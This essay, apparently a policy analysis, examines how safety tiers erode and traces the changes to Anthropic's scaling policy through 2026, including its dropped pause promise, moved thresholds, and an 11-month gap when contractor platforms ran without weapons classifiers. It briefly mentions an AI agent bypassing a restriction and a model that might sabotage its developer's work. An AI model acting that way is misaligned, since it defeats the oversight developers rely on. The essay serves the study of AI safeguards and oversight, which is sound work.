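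Researchers could also test whether signs of drift predict accidents by giving experts the records of several plants, up to the same date, without revealing which plant later had an accident. If the experts couldn't identify it, the signs would be much less useful than accident reports suggest.

AI developers will see many small anomalies, such as an agent that bypasses a minor restriction without doing harm. Anthropic suspended live internet access in October 2026 rather than accept such incidents. Developers will find it harder to react that way to the fiftieth incident. Setting a limit on the number of incidents in advance would help.

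### Erosion or justified relaxation?

A rule that only gets stricter wastes money, as complaints about British nuclear regulation show. Reviewers can tell a good relaxation from erosion by checking whether new evidence of lower risk came first. This includes evidence that a protection does less than people thought, because removing a useless protection doesn't raise the risk.

| Change | What people knew beforehand | Verdict |
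|---|---|---|
| Linux stops using KPTI on newer processors | The processors no longer have the Meltdown flaw | Justified |
| Linux relaxes protections for sandboxed programs, 2021 | One protection did little while programs shared cores, and the default discouraged a better one | Mostly justified, but nobody had checked all the affected programs |
| Ubuntu removes protections from Intel's graphics software, 2025 | The kernel had its own protections, and nobody knew of an attack | Reasonable for a personal computer, less certain for shared machines |
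| US bank thresholds rise, 2018–2019 | Midsize banks tended to be less complex than the largest ones | Weak for a bank that then tripled in size |
| NASA accepts O-ring damage, 1981–1986 | Earlier flights had survived it | Erosion |

The table omits Buncefield and Triton because nobody there had decided to accept a higher risk. A protection has eroded if it has weakened and nobody can find a decision to allow that.

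The most common bad evidence of safety is a lucky run without accidents. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Even if the chance of disaster on each flight were 12%, there would be about a 5% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record couldn't rule out a risk just below that 12%. As a rough rule, *n* successes rule out only risks above 3 ÷ *n*, so a developer would need about 3,000 uneventful deployments to show that the chance of a disaster in each is below 1 in 1,000. Those deployments would also have to resemble the next one. The earlier shuttle flights didn't meet this condition, because Challenger's final launch took place on a colder morning.

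The evidence for removing a protection should also predate the decision to remove it, because people who have already decided can usually find a study that supports them. A reviewer can check what the first written proposal cited. If it cited only the capability lost to the protection, or how much time had passed, the company should keep the protection until someone has measured the risk without it.

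A relaxation can be justified when it is made but not later. For example, the case for lighter rules on Silicon Valley Bank was stronger when it had $71 billion in assets than when it had $211 billion. Whoever approves a relaxation should therefore write down what would reverse it, such as a new attack, a certain rate of growth or a different kind of user.

### How common is erosion?

The cases above show how tiers can weaken, but not how often, because nobody writes long reports about places where the safeguards stayed in place. Except for the processor settings, these cases are famous because of the explosion, the attack, the bank run or the lost crew.

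Suppose there are 1,000 fuel depots and 100 of them have a disabled switch. Each depot with a disabled switch has a 1 in 200 chance of a large explosion over ten years, and the others have almost none. On average there will be one explosion every 20 years, and investigators will find a disabled switch every time. They would find the same if 500 depots had disabled switches and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion over ten years. Investigators therefore can't tell from the accident reports whether the fault is rare and very dangerous or common and less dangerous.

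Someone who studied only accidents would also miss the cases where requirements became stricter, such as the rules for NERC's low tier and Britain's radiation targets, and would conclude that tiers always weaken.

Inspecting depots at random gives better evidence than inspecting them only after an accident. If inspectors visited 60 randomly chosen depots and found a disabled switch at six, the best estimate of the share of depots with a disabled switch would be 10%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 20%. Repeating the visits every few years would show whether the share was rising.

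AI developers could do this more easily than oil companies, because their auditors wouldn't have to travel to a depot. An auditor could pick 100 strict-tier deployments at random each month and check whether the monitor was running, whether the agent's permissions matched the form, and who had last approved an exception. If 1% of deployments had lost a protection, a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would need to sample about 300 for a 95% chance.

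## How AI developers' tiers have moved since 2023

AI developers have had written tiers for only three years. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and by March 2026 another 11 companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, a research institute. Anthropic's policy is worth following closely because the company logs each change and usually gives a reason.

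### Nine versions

Under the original policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and would pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. The table summarises the eight later versions, based mostly on Anthropic's log.

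| Version | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; Anthropic has to argue that a model is well below each threshold | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own triggers more tests, not stricter safeguards; six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
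| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports, which also cover some unreleased models; public safety goals | No promise to pause; the strongest safeguards become recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1, early April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may still pause in situations the policy doesn't list | Little of substance, though Anthropic rewords the threshold for automated research |
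| 3.2, late April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside review and has to approve the reviewers | Nothing |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A less extreme disaster is enough to count under the threshold for new weapons | The same threshold requires a model to replace scarce experts, not just help significantly |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic has to disclose each redaction in its public reports | At least 200 employees see the unredacted reports, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance |

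The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, helps choose the company's directors. Its new powers matter because Anthropic's management otherwise judges its own risk assessments. By August 2026, the Trust had not used its power to demand a review.

Some of the looser rules may have improved protection. Anthropic dropped the three-month timetable because it had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. Another change in 2024 let the company use access controls and monitoring, instead of the safeguards it required for public use, on models available only to staff, testers and other trusted people. This is a sensible way to preserve capability where the stakes are lower, but it depends on the monitoring being in operation.

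Other developers have also moved their thresholds, sometimes in different directions. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, treated persuasion as one of its main risks, but the 2025 version left persuasion to the company's ordinary usage rules. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Both companies could read the same research, so the difference probably reflects judgement more than evidence.

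### ASL-3 and the insiders

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer make a strong case that the model couldn't help a novice make a biological weapon, though it hadn't shown that the model could. The safeguards included classifiers and the other protections that Anthropic still plans for known weapons. They also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. This is the clearest tightening in the log, and Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop such classifiers.

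It also supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models helped. The results were ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. A developer that required proof before adding safeguards would still not have added them.

Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the standard. ASL-3 had required defenses against all insiders except the most sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. Anthropic explained that the danger comes from large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

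The explanation is reasonable, but an employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give many people unguarded access. It also contains no new evidence that employees had become less of a threat, so Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023. Anthropic made it a week before the standard took effect, which suggests that the deadline was a factor.

### Why the promise to pause became a recommendation

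In version 2.2, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, and made the most demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, only recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed the thresholds, so it had only a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher levels' requirements, since RAND had described its own top security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it paused alone.

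Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0, defended the change. He acknowledged that its biggest part was the move away from the implied promise to pause. According to Williams and Freund, part of the case for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky also stressed how much work ASL-3 had taken and thought sufficient regulation was unlikely.

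This defence is strongest on incentives. A plant manager who has to shut the plant after reporting a fault will be tempted to report fewer faults. A rigid promise can also misdirect effort. For instance, a company that has promised to protect its model weights might neglect duller security work that would prevent more harm.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They pointed out that Anthropic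 had not lowered any existing safeguard.

None of Anthropic's reasons is evidence that its models had become less dangerous. The best case for the change is that a pause by one developer would protect people less than assumed, which can justify a relaxation if true. But Anthropic gave up the promise because of a forecast, since it wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

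The new safety goals can still have some effect without a threat to pause. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed, by January 2027, to find jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. It declared the goal met on 6 October 2026. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, but it did build an automated testing system that it might otherwise have put off.

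### Clauses about rivals

The old promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to act in that case.

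OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first confirm that the rival has done so, judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

Until 2026, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to raise them in certain situations, which are listed in an appendix table. In that table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated research.

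| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no rival will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
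| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard prevents less harm if attackers can switch to a rival's unprotected model. A developer that keeps the safeguard may also lose customers, and with them the money and influence to make AI safer.

The argument against letting developers relax their safeguards when a rival's are weaker is that the least careful developer then sets the level for everyone. If a careless company blocks 50% of dangerous requests and a careful one blocks 95%, the careful company could drop to 51% and still be more protective. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

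Anthropic's version has a different weakness, which is that a single careless rival cancels the promise in the second row. If each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument for safety, there is only a 41% chance that all four can. Neither promise to delay applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation that originally worried Anthropic. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

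Anthropic would also need strong evidence about its rivals' safeguards, and developers keep much of that evidence secret. When an outside evaluator examined Anthropic's progress in October 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluator found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. If rivals do the same, Anthropic will rarely know enough for its promise to take effect.

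The case for adjusting to rivals is strongest for misuse and much weaker for a model that might sabotage its developer's work. A rival's carelessness doesn't make that sabotage less harmful, and the two companies' risks add up.

One part of the new policy makes the exception harder to use. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, and Anthropic must publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards.

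### Two rewritten thresholds

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two thresholds since February.

Anthropic's February threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since May, it has covered only models that could replace the rare specialist such a team would otherwise need. Anthropic said this would better track the threat it was concerned about. The new wording is stricter in one respect, because it covers weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, while the February version required damage "far beyond" that.

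The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that, according to the August report, Anthropic's models may significantly help the relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. The models may therefore have been near or past the old threshold when Anthropic replaced it, and a threshold doesn't work as a warning if the developer moves it just as models approach it. The change probably had little practical effect, since Fable's classifiers already covered nearly all of biology when it came out in June.

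In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that every leading developer will change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. He thinks developers should sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise nobody could risk writing strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model is about to reach it, even if keeping the rule has real drawbacks and looks silly at the time.

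The threshold for automated research has moved even more often. Anthropic added it in 2024 and has rewritten it four times. In 2025 it had two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic then had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 kept only the upper level, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and changed the requirement to make a case into a recommendation.

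In July 2026, Anthropic specified in version 3.4 that its threshold isn't met when AI tools greatly speed up research but only make up for a slowdown with other causes. Suppose models' effective scale used to grow 9-fold a year, and would now grow only 3-fold without AI's help but still grows 9-fold with it. AI has doubled the rate of progress, since 3 × 3 = 9, but models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway process, and steady progress might just continue. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, although the company could by then be relying on AI for half of its progress.

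### An acceleration of 1.97

The following month, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". Anthropic also said the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures.

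In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. The same day, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

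Outsiders can't settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that it is heavily redacted and warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, "less than 2" is a poor description of an estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error. When a measurement falls this close to a threshold, a developer should publish the range and apply the stricter rules.

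Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the declaration in a filing for the company's planned share sale, but found no announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to have reached the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

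Acting on a forecast is the right approach here. The benchmarks that reveal faster progress come out after the research that caused it, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had once noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But as Zinner points out, the public can't check the forecast, and the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

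How much the declaration requires is also unclear. Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If Anthropic as a whole has crossed it but no single model has, the company could argue that the requirement doesn't apply yet. It should rule out that reading before its next report.

### Did Anthropic meet its own requirements?

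METR had already challenged Anthropic's first risk report, from February, which rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes in response. In May, METR (2026) published a second version of its review to account for them, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

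The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no checks that could stop even the less skilled attackers ASL-3 mainly guards against.

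This lasted throughout ASL-3's first 11 months. The policy let Anthropic use access controls and monitoring instead of the public safeguards for people it had good reason to trust, but vetting of these contractors was weak and no monitor was working. Leaving this bypass in place eroded the tier. Anthropic missed it in its February report because it hadn't considered these platforms a source of risk.

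Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and other users had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers.
- 62 came from neither. Staff read all of these, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

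That is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming, because Anthropic also admits that an attacker could probably have been hired as a red-teamer, and their requests would have looked like everyone else's. If 30 of the 378 conversations were checked and none were bad, there could still be about 35 bad ones among the other 348, which a few people could have read in a few days.

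Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist, and it retroactively raised its February rating from very low to low. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this included access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic ended the access the day it learned of it.

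### Limits that go stale

A tier can also weaken without anyone changing or breaking a rule. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵. As training methods improve, capable models need fewer operations to train and fall below these fixed thresholds.

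Anthropic's policy illustrates ordinary progress with a year in which algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls quickly:

| Years after the limit is set | Operations needed for the same ability | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | At the limit | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No | Barely |
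| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit set at that level therefore misses some of the advanced models it is meant to cover. The EU's lower limit probably still covers many of them, and the European Commission can also add a model below the limit because of its abilities or its number of users. This is a better design because regulators can use the limit to decide where to look first without exempting a model just because its developer trained it efficiently.

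The EU puts high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, in a separate tier, and most of the duties for that tier were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until technical standards were ready, with final deadlines of December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It proposed the delay because the standards were late, which is not evidence that these uses had become safer. Companies would have struggled to comply without standards, but a shorter delay, with basic duties such as keeping records and reporting serious errors applying in the meantime, would have left people less exposed.

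### Did evidence come first?

Applying the test for a justified relaxation to the main changes gives mixed results.

| Change | Basis for it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Less frequent assessments, 2024 | Frequent deadlines had made the tests worse | Mostly justified |
| ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Anthropic could no longer rule out serious help with weapons | Tightening, before the evidence was conclusive |
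| Insiders excluded from ASL-3, May 2025 | An argument about which threats matter | Weak, and suspiciously close to the deadline |
| No promise to pause, February 2026 | A forecast that rivals wouldn't pause | More honest, but no evidence of lower risk |
| New-weapons threshold, May 2026 | A narrower view of the threat | Weak, because models may already have met the old wording |
| Automated-research threshold, July 2026 | Steady progress needn't run away | Reasonable, but hard for outsiders to check |
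| Automated-research threshold declared met, November 2026 | A forecast of faster progress | Tightening, with unclear consequences |

Anthropic has never removed a major safeguard from its public models after finding that the danger was smaller than expected. It has made some classifiers more accurate instead, as with Fable's biology safeguards. Most of the loosening has affected future safeguards, so much of its effect would appear only with models that don't exist yet.

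There has been no catastrophe to test any of these changes, and three years without one would be likely even if some of them had been serious mistakes. The record also makes companies that publish little look better, so ranking developers by their known failures would put the most open one near the bottom. Outsiders know about the contractors because Anthropic told them, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

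Anthropic could show how much the change in wording of its weapons threshold mattered, which is one of the open questions, without revealing any secrets. Its next risk report could rate each model against both the February 2026 wording and the current one, so readers could see whether any model crosses the old threshold but not the new one.
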